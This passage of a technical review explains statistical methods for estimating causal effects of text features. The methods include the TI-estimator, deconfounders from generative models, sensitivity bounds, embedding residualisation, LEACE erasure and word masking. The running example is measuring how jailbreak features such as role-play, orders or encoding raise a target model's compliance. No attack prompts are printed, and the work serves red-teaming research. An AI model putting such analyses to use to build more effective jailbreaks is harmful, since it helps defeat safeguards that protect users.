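$$\hat\tau=\frac1{n_1}\sum_i\left[T_i\big(Y_i-\hat Q_0(X_i)\big)-(1-T_i)\frac{\hat g_i}{1-\hat g_i}\big(Y_i-\hat Q_0(X_i)\big)\right].$$

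The first part compares each role-play prompt's outcome with its predicted outcome without role-play. The second part measures the same predictor's error on prompts that lack role-play, weighted to resemble the role-play prompts, and subtracts that error.

Suppose the predictor is poor and, for prompts without role-play, gives 45% for long ones and 28% for short ones instead of 55% and 25%. Outcome regression alone would estimate the effect as (400 × 15 + 100 × 2)/500, or 12.4 points. The pairs still separate long prompts from short ones, so the propensity scores are still 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted errors are therefore 7.4 points, and subtracting them gives the correct effect of 5 points. This tolerance for rough predictions is the method's main theoretical advantage. For valid confidence intervals, the typical prediction error must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ with outcome regression,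 but only faster than $1/n^{1/4}$ with the TI-estimator. With 10,000 prompts and ignoring constants, these thresholds are 0.01 and 0.1.

The correction fails if the predictors ignore length altogether. They then give 31% and 54% for every prompt, so all the pairs are identical, every propensity score is 0.5, and the estimate returns to the raw gap of 23 points. An ordinary doubly robust estimator can still be accurate when its outcome model is wrong, because its propensity scores are estimated separately. Here the propensity scores are computed from the outcome model's predictions, so they also omit any confounder that the outcome model misses.

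The opposite failure occurs when the feature leaks into the pair. The predictor for $Q_0$ is trained only on prompts without role-play, in which any trace of role-play is constant, so the training data do not determine how that trace affects its predictions. If it happens to lower every role-play prompt's prediction by 17 points, long prompts get 38% with role-play and 55% without, and short prompts get 8% and 25%. The pair then identifies role-play exactly, and the propensity scores return to 0 and 1. The key assumption in Gui and Veitch's argument is that the predictions depend only on the confounding parts of the text.

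Gui and Veitch tested the TI-estimator on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes. Without adjustment, the bias was about 1.1 or 2.1, depending on the strength of confounding. Outcome regression reduced it to between 0.08 and 0.56, and the TI-estimator to between 0.002 and 0.11. The 95% confidence intervals from outcome regression contained the true effect in at most 2% of runs, compared with 57% to 87% for the TI-estimator. Gui and Veitch attributed the TI-estimator's shortfall from 95% to inaccurate outcome predictions, since coverage came close to 95% in the data sets with the most accurate predictions. Coverage also depended on how the propensity score was estimated. A simple nearest-neighbour method is good enough in theory, but coverage with it ranged from 0% to 39%.

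On real data, estimates can depend heavily on the details of the analysis. Both teams estimated how politeness affects the chance that a consumer complaint gets a response within 15 days, where the true effect is unknown. Pryzant and colleagues had a raw gap of +3.0 points and a TextCause estimate of 10.3. Gui and Veitch, following what they describe as the same pipeline, had a raw gap of −3.8 points and a TI estimate of 20.0, with an interval from 17.1 to 22.9. Gui and Veitch estimated the effect on polite complaints only, which could explain part of the difference between the adjusted figures but not the change of sign in the raw ones.

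To use the TI-estimator on jailbreak prompts, an analyst would need compliance to be predictable from the text. Predicting it is hard when compliance is rare and each prompt has a single yes-or-no response, because the predictors may give nearly the same low probability for every prompt. Averaging compliance over several responses to each prompt would give the predictors a less noisy target.

### Using the internal state of a generating model

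Both methods learn their representation from the same data they use to estimate the effect. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, take the representation from a language model that produced the text. When an open-weight model writes a text, the analyst can record its internal state, which is the numbers in its last hidden layer. With randomness switched off, that state determines the text, so it must contain every feature of the text, including confounders that nobody has named.

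Since the internal state $R$ also determines the feature, adjusting for it directly would violate overlap. Imai and Nakamura therefore train a network to compress $R$ into a smaller summary $f(R)$, which they call a deconfounder, by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(Y_i-\mu_{T_i}\big(f(R_i)\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the outcome predictors with and without the feature. They then estimate the propensity score from $f(R)$, on different observations, and put everything into the doubly robust formula. The objective resembles those above except that nothing in it predicts the treatment. They argue that the treatment term in Gui and Veitch's objective, which they also found in the code for TextCause, is a mistake for text treatments. Gui and Veitch include it to stop the network from discarding confounders that are entangled with the feature. Imai and Nakamura reply that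 a summary which predicts the treatment as well as the full text does must have the full text's overlap problem.

The key assumption is separability. The outcome must depend on the text only through the feature and a set of confounders, the confounders must not determine the feature, and changing the feature must not change the confounders. In one example, the feature is a male pronoun and the confounder is whether the person is a lawyer or doctor. A writer can change "he is a lawyer" to "she is a lawyer" without changing the profession, even if men are lawyers more often in the collection. In another, the feature is the title "Mr." and the confounder is a male pronoun. Separability fails here because changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also changes "her" to "his".

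Imperative tone is probably separable from topic, since a writer can phrase a request on any topic as an order or a question. Role-play is not separable from the mention of a character. It is also not separable from length if the scene-setting is what makes prompts long, and the method then can't determine how much of the effect is due to role-play and how much to length.

**Simulations.** Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, write 4,000 biographies of invented politicians, then simulated readers' ratings of them. The feature was military background. When separability held, their method's 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, even with strong confounding and with as few as 1,000 texts. The TextCause outcome model's intervals missed the true effect far too often in every setting. The TI-estimator's intervals became unreliable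 under strong confounding, where 45% of its propensity scores were so extreme that they had to be capped. When the confounder was a topic that overlapped heavily with the feature, every method did badly. The propensity scores from $f(R)$ then fell close to 0 for texts without the feature, which an analyst could have taken as a warning.

They also reanalysed a real experiment in which 1,886 people rated politicians' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 5,291 ratings, 7% were for biographies that mentioned military service.

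| Method | Effect of military background | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TextCause outcome model | −4.3 | −4.31 to −4.24 |
| TI-estimator | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |
| Imai and Nakamura's method | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |

The true effect is unknown, but an estimate of 46 points on a 100-point scale is not credible, and every propensity score behind it was below 0.01 or above 0.99. Neubrander and colleagues found that a penalty on treatment information reduced error relative to TextCause and most versions of the TI-estimator. Together, these results count against using either method on jailbreak prompts without checking overlap first. However, both comparisons come from work proposing a new method, and choices such as network size can favour one method over another.

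The experiment has to assign texts to readers at random. This is easy when the reader is a language model, because the analyst can submit every prompt to the same target model, with the same settings, in a fresh conversation. The original writer can then affect the response only through the text. This isn't true of logs of past conversations, where the users, dates and model versions differ.

Imai and Nakamura also ask a model to repeat an existing text word for word and record its internal state while it does. In their simulations, this gave more precise estimates than using the state from when the text was first generated. An analyst could process a collection of existing jailbreak prompts the same way, using any open-weight model, not necessarily the target. The analyst would need to check that each repetition is exact, because a safety-trained model may refuse to repeat a harmful prompt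 or may follow its instructions instead.

The guarantee that the internal state contains everything is also weaker in practice, because it applies to the whole hidden layer and Imai and Nakamura keep only the part for the last token. In Llama 3, that part is 4,096 numbers, while the whole layer has about 2.3 million for a jailbreak prompt of 555 tokens, the average in Shen and colleagues' collection. Keeping only the last token worked in Imai and Nakamura's simulations with short biographies, but a long prompt that combines several tricks has more information to fit into the same 4,096 numbers.

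Imai and Nakamura (2026) extend the method in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* and call the extension GenAI-Powered Inference. In a study of whether censoring a social media post makes censorship of the same user's later posts more likely, they compared internal states with ready-made embeddings. A recent embedding model gave results similar to the internal states, but an older one, Sentence-BERT, reversed the sign of the effect. So the internal state is not always necessary, but the choice of representation can change the conclusion.

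The size of the network also matters. Once each group has its own predictor, information about the feature alone does not help to predict the outcome, but the objective doesn't penalise keeping it. In a simulation with 5,000 observations, 16 of 4,096 coordinates determined the treatment and the others carried the confounders. A suitably small network had an average error of 1.7, and its intervals contained the true effect 96.5% of the time. An oversized one had an error of 3.3 and coverage of 76%. Its error was about the same as that of a network trained to predict the treatment, which had an error of 3.4 and coverage of 85%. The true effect was only 1, so even the small network's estimates were often far off, although its wide intervals reflected the uncertainty. Imai and Nakamura recommend choosing the network that best predicts outcomes for new texts, since information about the treatment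 alone should not improve those predictions.

Many responses cannot make up for too few texts. In another application, 3,317 people compared pairs of political arguments, which used 14 rhetorical elements such as appeals to authority or personal attacks. There were 13,268 comparisons but only 336 different arguments. Imai and Nakamura judged this too few for their general method and assumed that each element adds a fixed amount to an argument's persuasiveness:

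$$\log\frac{P(Y\le k)}{P(Y>k)}=\delta_k+\beta_{T_j}-\beta_{T_{j'}}+h(R_j)-h(R_{j'}).$$

Here $Y$ records whether a person preferred argument $j$, preferred argument $j'$ or rated them equal, $\delta_k$ is a cut-off, $\beta$ is the contribution of the rhetorical element, and $h(R)$ is the contribution of everything else in the text. In the estimates, appeals to authority were the most persuasive, and personal attacks reduced persuasiveness. A similar model could compare many jailbreak features at once, but it cannot represent role-play working only in combination with another feature, such as a claim of special privileges. Shen and colleagues' dataset has 1,405 prompts, more than the smallest sample in the biography simulations, but many are near-copies, so the effective number of texts is lower.

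### How much an omission could matter

Any of these representations may have lost a confounder, and good overlap does not reveal the loss. Lin and colleagues, in their work on isolated effects, estimate how large the resulting bias could be. Let $S$ be whatever representation the analyst uses for the rest of the text, such as a list of measured properties or an embedding. Their estimator is

$$\hat\tau=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big[\hat g(1,S_j)-\hat g(0,S_j)\big]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat\gamma_i\big(Y_i-\hat g(T_i,S_i)\big).$$

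In this formula $\hat g$ predicts the outcome. The first sum runs over $m$ texts from the population of interest, and the second over the $n$ texts with recorded outcomes. If the two populations are the same, $\gamma$ is the usual inverse propensity weight, with a minus sign for texts that lack the feature, and the formula is the ordinary doubly robust one. The estimate is valid only if $S$ includes everything in the rest of the text that confounds the comparison. Lin and colleagues doubt that any representation of language does, so they measure two properties of it:

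$$\sigma^2=E\big[(Y-g(T,S))^2\big],\qquad \nu^2=E\big[\gamma^2\big].$$

They call the first fidelity and the second overlap, and smaller is better for both. A low $\sigma^2$ means that the representation predicts the outcome well, and a low $\nu^2$ means that no prompt needs an extreme weight. The bias from omitted properties then satisfies

$$|\text{bias}|\le\sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

$C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the omitted properties would explain, and $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight. The analyst cannot observe either, so has to propose values for both. Dividing the estimate by $\sigma\nu$ gives the robustness value, the product $C_YC_D$ at which the bias could cancel the effect entirely.

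The invented collection of a thousand prompts shows how this works.

| Adjusting for | Estimate | $\sigma$ | $\nu$ | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 points | 0.481 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| Length | 5 points | 0.466 | 2.5 | 0.04 |

Suppose the analyst has left out length. Length would explain 6.2% of the remaining variation in compliance, so $C_Y$ is 0.25, and it would raise the average squared weight from 4 to 6.25, so $C_D$ is 0.75. The bound is 0.481 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 18 points, which equals the bias in the raw gap. Adding length to the adjustment improves fidelity but worsens overlap, which Lin and colleagues call the fidelity–overlap trade-off. Their two measures quantify the confounder trap.

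The table also shows why a representation should not be chosen for its high robustness value. The badly confounded estimate scores six times higher than the correct one because it is larger. The measure concerns whether an omitted property could change the sign of an effect, and length does not change the sign here. A weak omitted property, explaining 1% of the remaining variation in compliance and raising the average squared weight by 18%, could account for the entire adjusted estimate of 5 points.

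Lin and colleagues tested the estimator on Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes, which depended on ten categories of words. As they increased the number of categories they adjusted for from two to nine, the estimates moved towards the true effects, $\sigma^2$ fell and $\nu^2$ rose. The gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap, but overlap was never poor in those data.

Their second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. Every interval was wide enough to include both the trial's result and zero, so the test is weak evidence about accuracy, but it is more informative about representations. An embedding from the model MPNet had far worse overlap than any other representation. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved overlap, left fidelity about the same and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence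 interval. For several representations the estimate of $\nu^2$ was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares and may be a sign of noise or of a severe overlap problem. The two representations with the highest robustness values were a set of seven attributes that a language model had extracted from each post, such as details of the user's health, and a set of scores on a fixed list of interpretable categories.

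Adjusting for a short list of meaningful properties instead of an embedding would be practical for jailbreak prompts too. An analyst could measure length, tone, topic and the number of other tricks in each prompt. The feature itself needs accurate labels, because the bound does not cover errors in them. To choose plausible values for $C_Y$ and $C_D$, Lin and colleagues leave out properties that they have measured and calculate how much explanatory power is lost each time. In a study of role-play, the analyst could do this with length, then tone, then topic. The sign of the estimate is fairly secure if an unmeasured property would have to be several times as influential as any of these to cancel the effect, but not if one about as influential as tone would be enough.

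## Removing the feature's trace from an embedding or a text

Training a representation may or may not discard its information about role-play. An analyst can remove that information deliberately by editing a finished embedding, or by hiding the words that define the feature before a model learns from the text. It is hard to know how much to remove, because length and tone also predict role-play, and adjustment requires keeping information about them.

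### Residualising an embedding

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues use residualisation, which subtracts from each embedding coordinate the part that the feature predicts. The procedure has three steps:

1. Rotate the embeddings by principal component analysis, so that the first coordinate captures as much of the variation between texts as possible, the second as much as possible of what is left, and so on.
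2. For each coordinate $x_j$, fit a model that predicts it from the feature alone, using other texts.
3. Replace the coordinate with the prediction error, $\tilde x_j=x_j-\hat x_j$.

For a yes-or-no feature such as role-play, the best prediction of a prompt's embedding is its group's mean. Residualisation therefore subtracts the role-play mean from the embedding of every role-play prompt and the other group's mean from the embedding of every other prompt, so both groups then average zero on every coordinate.

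A cruder alternative is to delete the first principal component and keep the rest. This makes sense if the feature is the largest source of variation between the texts, as it often was in Feldman and colleagues' data. There, residualising made the first component much worse at predicting the feature and hardly affected the other components.

They also prove a limit on the bias that remains after adjusting for a cleaned embedding $\tilde X$. Let $\tau(\tilde x)$ be the true average effect among texts whose cleaned embedding is $\tilde x$, and let $\tilde\tau(\tilde x)$ be the gap in average outcome between such texts with and without the feature. Then

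$$|\tau(\tilde x)-\tilde\tau(\tilde x)|\le 2L\delta.$$

The term $\delta$ measures how much the rest of the text still differs between the two groups once the cleaned embedding is held fixed. It is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one group's texts must move to match the distribution of the other's. The most that the expected outcome can change per unit of that distance is $L$. The result also requires overlap given $\tilde X$.

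In the example of the thousand invented prompts, suppose the distance between a long and a short prompt is 1. Long prompts succeed 30 percentage points more often, so $L$ is 30 points. Without any adjustment, 80% of role-play prompts and 20% of the others are long, so $\delta$ is 0.6. The product $L\delta$ is 18 points, which equals the bias in the raw gap. The stated limit, $2L\delta$, is 36 points, but the factor of 2 is unnecessary because the proof gives a limit of $L\delta$.

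An analyst can't calculate this limit for real prompts, because $\delta$ compares properties that nobody has measured. The theorem describes what a good cleaned embedding would achieve, but it doesn't show that subtracting group means produces one.

### What residualisation does to a confounder

Suppose the analyst regresses compliance on role-play and the residualised coordinates:

$$Y=a+\tau T+b^{\top}\tilde x+\text{error}.$$

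Least squares makes the average prediction equal the average outcome in each group. The residualised coordinates average zero in both groups, so they drop out of these averages whatever the value of $b$:

$$\bar Y_1=\hat a+\hat\tau,\qquad \bar Y_0=\hat a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\tau=\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0.$$

The adjusted estimate equals the raw gap, and adding coordinates or a penalty on $b$ would not change this. Weighting also gives the raw gap if the analyst estimates propensity scores by logistic regression, because every prompt then gets the same score.

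In the invented collection, length is 1 for long prompts and 0 for short ones. Its mean is 0.8 among prompts with role-play and 0.2 among those without.

| | Prompts | Residualised length | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, long | 400 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Role-play, short | 100 | −0.8 | 30% |
| No role-play, long | 100 | 0.8 | 55% |
| No role-play, short | 400 | −0.2 | 25% |

A regression predicts all four compliance rates exactly with a baseline of 31%, 23 points for role-play and 30 points per unit of residualised length. It still estimates the effect of role-play as 23 points instead of 5, because prompts with equal residuals no longer have equal lengths. The regression compares a long role-play prompt, whose residual is 0.2, with a hypothetical prompt without role-play that has the same residual. That prompt would have a length of 0.4, between short and long.

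A flexible learner, such as a decision tree, has a different problem. The four residuals all differ, so it can identify exactly which prompts use role-play (0.2 and −0.8) and which don't (0.8 and −0.2). Overlap then fails, as it does with a raw embedding, whereas the original length variable caused neither this problem nor the earlier one.

Real embedding coordinates are continuous, so their residuals need not separate the groups this cleanly. The loss of confounding information is more general. Suppose a coordinate equals $\alpha_jT+\beta_jZ$ plus noise, where $Z$ is a confounder. The difference between the group means is

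$$\alpha_j+\beta_j(\bar Z_1-\bar Z_0).$$

The first term is the feature's trace, which the analyst wants to remove, and the second is the imbalance in the confounder, which the analyst needs to keep for adjustment. Residualisation subtracts their sum, so it cannot remove one without the other. It works perfectly on a coordinate that is only a noisy copy of role-play, because $\beta_j$ is 0 there and only noise remains. It is also harmless when the confounder is balanced between the groups, but then the raw gap needs no correction for that confounder.

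### The test on steered texts

Feldman and colleagues tested residualisation on texts that they had language models write. To vary one concept at a time they used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Many of these numbers correspond to a recognisable concept, such as insults or Marxism, and each has a direction $v$ in the internal state. Adding the direction while the model writes steers the text towards the concept:

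$$a'=a+\alpha\lVert a\rVert v.$$

Here $a$ is the internal state, $\lVert a\rVert$ is its size and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Three open-weight models responded to 300 texts from each of three collections: remarks at Californian council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit comments. Using nine concepts for each model and collection, and 25 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.2, produced 607,500 responses.

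Steering changes more than the target feature. In one example, a model responded to a remark in favour of banning leaf blowers. Without steering, the response supported the ban. With mild steering towards insults, it politely opposed the ban, and with stronger steering it mocked the speaker. Comparing the first and last responses would mix the effect of rudeness with that of the change in stance, which is why the study adjusts for embeddings.

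The researchers simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5, using 200 combinations of formulas. The table gives the average size of the bias.

| Model that wrote the texts | Raw embedding | Residualised | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Both methods remove most of the bias, but the remaining bias is still a fifth to a third of the true effect. The typical error in the effects estimated for particular kinds of text fell from around 4.5 to between 2.0 and 2.5. Bias was hardest to remove from the estimates for the political advertisements, where it was still 2.14 after residualisation.

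These figures exclude concepts that responded poorly to steering, for which the bias with raw embeddings was smaller, at about 2. Residualisation reduced it to below 0.5 for Gemma and Llama. For Qwen, however, the average bias after residualisation was 379, with a standard deviation of 1,279, so a few enormous errors must account for most of it. Dropping the first component gave a bias of 0.8 in the same cases. Analysts therefore can't assume that residualising each coordinate is safe when a feature is weakly expressed.

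Two design choices limit what the main result means for jailbreak prompts. The first is how the researchers selected and weighted the texts. They kept an original text only if it had led to responses in both the high-intensity and the low-intensity group, and they weighted the responses so that each original text counted equally in both. This largely balanced topic, which is probably the main confounder in most collections, before any adjustment. Jailbreak prompts found online have no common originals that would allow this balancing.

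The second is that the researchers simulated the outcomes from the residualised coordinates. The method therefore adjusts for the same variables that determine the outcome, and residualisation has already given those variables nearly equal means in the two groups. If the outcome is a linear function of them, almost no confounding remains. The simulation used linear, sine, hyperbolic tangent and square functions. Sines and hyperbolic tangents are close to straight lines for small inputs, and the inputs here were averages over many embedding coordinates, which are usually small. The unadjusted difference in means would therefore probably have been close to 5 in many of these simulations. The study shows that adjusting for a residualised embedding is much better than adjusting for a raw one, but it does not test whether residualising is better than making no adjustment, which is the comparison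 that matters when a collection is confounded.

The algebra above doesn't apply to dropping the first component, because this leaves the other coordinates' group means unequal. But the method assumes that steering made the feature the main difference between texts. In a collection of real prompts, the largest difference may well be topic or length. Dropping the first component would then remove a confounder and leave role-play in place.

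### Linear erasure

Researchers in fairness and interpretability had already worked out how to remove a concept from an embedding with as little other damage as possible. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for this. The aim is that a linear classifier can predict the concept no better with the edited embedding than without it.

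They prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean embedding. One direction of the proof is short. For the usual convex measures of error, a linear classifier's average error within a group is at least the error it would make if every text in the group sat at the group's mean. If the group means are equal, that would put all texts at the same point, where the classifier can only give one answer. Its error on the actual embeddings is therefore no lower than that of a constant answer.

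To equalise the means, let $d$ be the difference between the mean embeddings of the two groups, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. For a yes-or-no feature the formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-d\;\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}.$$

The fraction measures how far a text's embedding lies in the direction of the role-play group, after rescaling so that embeddings vary equally in all directions. This score is on average 1 higher with role-play than without it. Subtracting each embedding's score times $d$ from that embedding therefore makes the two groups' means equal. Among linear edits that do so, this one changes the embeddings least.

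The formula can be applied without knowing whether a given text has the feature. Belrose and colleagues also derive the smallest possible edit for when this is known, which is the same as residualisation except for a constant added to every text. The earlier algebra applies to both LEACE and residualisation. If the group means are equal, linear regression returns the raw gap. With length as the only coordinate, LEACE gives every invented prompt a length of 0.5, and the estimate is again 23 points.

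The damage is easy to miss because prediction accuracy barely falls. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, a small loss for most purposes. But if profession were a confounder, linear adjustment would need its association with gender, which the erasure has removed entirely from the embedding's linear structure.

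He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of the conflict. Applied to the invented prompts, it concerns any linear score that depends only on length, averaging $g_L$ for long prompts and $g_S$ for short ones whether or not they use role-play. The score's average is then higher for role-play prompts by

$$(0.8-0.2)(g_L-g_S).$$

Erasure makes this difference zero, so $g_L$ must equal $g_S$ and the score carries no information about length. Complete linear erasure of role-play leaves no clean linear measure of any property associated with role-play.

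The study concerned privacy and used images. In its medical example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. For jailbreak prompts, the tube corresponds to role-play and the diagnosis to a confounder such as length. A classifier's score in the study is how often it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

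| | Raw embedding | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |

Erasure makes a linear classifier much worse at predicting the diagnosis but barely affects a neural network. However, flexible classifiers could also still detect the tube. In 85 pairs of celebrity-face attributes, LEACE removed less than a tenth of what these classifiers could learn about the erased attribute among images that shared the other attribute. An analyst who switches to a flexible classifier to recover the confounders therefore also recovers much of the feature, which brings back the risk to overlap.

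Subtracting group means did even worse. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised the neural network's score for detecting the tube from 0.877 to 0.944 with one image model, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another. The table of residualised lengths shows how this can happen. All long prompts had a length of 1 before the subtraction. Afterwards, those with role-play had 0.2 and those without had 0.8, so the subtraction had added information about role-play to the length variable.

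He and colleagues propose erasing the feature separately within each value of the property to be kept. Among long prompts, length is the same with and without role-play, so this method would leave the length variable unchanged, and adjusting for it would give 5 points. In the X-ray data, the method cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. It helped much less when the two attributes were only weakly associated, and neural networks could still recover the tube. For causal adjustment, the greater limitation is that the method protects only confounders the analyst has measured, which could be included directly in the regression instead.

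### Masking the defining words

Neubrander and colleagues remove the feature from the text before learning a representation. In the simplest version, deletion masking, the analyst lists the words that define the feature and deletes them from every document. Other properties correlated with the feature stay in the text, so the representation can still capture them.

The method comes with an overlap guarantee. Let $Z$ be the true confounders, and suppose that the propensity score given $Z$, written $e^*(Z)$, always lies between $\alpha^*$ and $1-\alpha^*$. Let $W^-$ be the masked text, and assume that it reveals nothing about the feature beyond what $Z$ already does. For any representation $b$ of the masked text,

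$$P(T=1\mid b(W^-))=E\big[e^*(Z)\mid b(W^-)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average of numbers between $\alpha^*$ and $1-\alpha^*$, so it lies in that range too. In the invented collection, where length is the only confounder, every score from a masked prompt would be between 0.2 and 0.8, however powerful the embedding model is.

This guarantee doesn't ensure that the representation keeps the confounders. A representation that assigned the same numbers to every prompt would satisfy it, but every prompt would then have a score of 0.5 and the estimate would be the raw gap. A classifier's error rate in predicting the feature gives some indication of whether the confounders remain. In the invented collection, the benchmark is 20%, the error rate when predicting from length alone. A raw embedding brings the rate close to 0, while LEACE raises it to 50% for a linear classifier, which is the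 wrong target because it is well above the benchmark.

The topic-model simulations compare all three approaches, with two of the 20 topics defining the treatment. The true effect was 0.5, and the unadjusted difference in means had a bias of 0.110. The table gives the bias over 1,000 runs.

| Estimator | All topics | All topics after LEACE | Defining words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.0895 | 0.110 | 0.0085 |
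| Outcome regression | 0.0189 | 0.110 | 0.0093 |
| Doubly robust | 0.0198 | 0.110 | 0.0089 |

LEACE reproduced the unadjusted estimate each time, as the algebra predicts, so it removed no confounding. Yet it produced the best overlap of the three methods, with 0.02% of documents scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 1.7% after masking. An analyst who judged the methods by overlap alone would therefore have chosen LEACE.

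Masking outperformed the full set of topics less consistently. Its doubly robust estimate was closer to the truth in 62% of runs, and its weighted estimate in 83%. When the documents mixed many topics and each topic spread its probability over many words, regression on the full topics was very accurate and masking did not improve it. The conditions also suited masking, because the defining words formed two separate topics and the researchers identified those topics using the lists from which they had generated the documents.

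### Masking with language models

Deleting words breaks up sentences, which doesn't matter to a topic model but does to a language model. Neubrander and colleagues therefore replace each defining word with a blank marker. They train DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the masked texts to predict the outcome, the treatment and some other hidden words. They keep the treatment in the objective because confounders predict it. A further term penalises any estimated propensity score $g$ that leaves a chosen range from $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$:

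$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}(\alpha-g)^2 & g<\alpha\\ (g-1+\alpha)^2 & g>1-\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The markers can themselves reveal the feature, because if only treated texts contain a defining word, only treated texts contain a marker. The analyst therefore estimates the effect by running the trained model on the original texts instead of the masked ones, hoping that it never learned to link the defining words to the treatment. This reduced error in three of the four settings below and increased it in the other. The exact guarantee no longer applies. Under a weaker one, few scores can fall far outside the safe range if little treatment information has leaked, but the analyst can't measure the leak.

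The main test was the simulation with about 13,500 Amazon reviews, where the treatment was positive rather than negative wording. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the reported mean squared error. TextCause and the TI-estimator learn from the unmasked text.

| | Yes-or-no outcome, weak confounding | Yes-or-no outcome, strong | Continuous outcome, weak | Continuous outcome, strong |
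|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.152 | 0.235 | 0.606 | 1.060 |
| TextCause | 0.154 | 0.238 | 0.524 | 0.783 |
| TI-estimator, best version | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.157 | 0.205 |
| Masking and penalty | 0.062 | 0.107 | 0.140 | 0.210 |
| Masking only | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| Penalty only | 0.105 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.255 |

The full method beats the alternatives from earlier work in three of four settings and narrowly loses to the TI-estimator in the fourth. Masking without the penalty does at least as well as the full method in three of the four, even though only 16% to 27% of its propensity scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 87% to 98% for the full method. The penalty evidently moves more scores into this range without reliably improving the estimates, perhaps because it also suppresses information about confounders.

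Results also depend on the strength of the penalty at the start of training. For continuous outcomes, the two weakest of five starting values gave larger errors than the TI-estimator, up to 0.38 with strong confounding. Researchers can find the best value in a simulation because they know the true effect, but an analyst with real prompts would have to choose without knowing it. The share of scores in the preferred range is a poor guide to this choice, since it kept rising with the penalty after the error had stopped falling.

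The review data suited masking in two other ways. The researchers kept only reviews whose sentiment words were all positive or all negative, so the treatment was never ambiguous. They also extracted the confounders from the masked text, so hiding the sentiment words could not hide a confounder.

The last test used the 8,000 real consumer complaints, half of which had received a late response, to estimate whether hedged language changes the chance of a timely one. Hedged complaints got timely responses 3.3 percentage points less often. After masking, the estimate was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 2.3. The TI-estimator's intervals also included zero, but TextCause gave −2.2 points, with an interval from −4.6 to −0.5. Neubrander and colleagues conclude that hedging has no effect and that TextCause probably adjusted too little. They may be right, but the masked interval also includes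 the raw difference of −3.3, so the data are compatible with no confounding. Every propensity score from the masked method was between 0.1 and 0.9, but this is weak evidence that masking worked because the penalty pushes scores into that range.

### Which jailbreak features have words to mask

Masking suits features that consist of particular words. An instruction about how the reply should begin is usually one identifiable sentence, and thanks, apologies and greetings come from a short list of phrases. Many orders contain words such as "must", and many polite requests open with a standard phrase, so deleting these words leaves similar text in both cases.

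Even here, some words reveal both the feature and a confounder. The verb in an order often indicates what kind of help the writer wants, so hiding it would hide part of a confounder. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and using the original text at the estimation stage only partly solves it. Prompts that mix orders with polite questions pose another difficulty, since the Amazon test excluded the equivalent reviews.

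Role-play is harder to mask. An analyst can delete the sentence that assigns the character, but later sentences may mention the character's name, habits or manner of speaking. The masked prompt then still reveals the role-play, so the guarantee fails. Deleting those sentences too would make the prompt much shorter and remove some of its topic, but the adjustment needs the prompt's original length and topic.

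Some features have no defining words. A fictional scenario may run through an entire prompt, and an implied purpose can depend on how ordinary words combine, as in the pair of prompts OpenAI gave to o3, one of which hinted more strongly at harm. If the feature is that the writer has encoded or translated the request, every word reveals it, so masking would leave an empty prompt. For features like these, Neubrander and colleagues suggest using the penalty without masking, because it needs no word list. In all four Amazon settings, the penalty alone had a smaller error than no adjustment but did worse than masking alone. It also doesn't guarantee overlap.

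Masking can fail on copied prompts even when the feature's defining words are easy to list. If every prompt in a family of near-copies uses role-play, the family's other stock sentences are enough to identify the feature after masking. Treating family membership as a confounder would satisfy the assumption about the masked text, but the confounders would then lack overlap because the family has no prompts without role-play, and masking can't fix that.

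## Rewriting prompts to change one feature at a time

If a collection has no comparable prompts without role-play, a language model can write them. The analyst asks it to remove the role-play and leave everything else unchanged, then submits both versions to the target model and compares the results. Rewriting also suits features that are spread across a whole prompt, with no specific words to mask. The method doesn't need propensity scores, because every prompt occurs both with and without the feature. The main difficulty is that the rewriting model, like a model steered while it writes, may change more than the analyst intended.

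### Single and double rewriting

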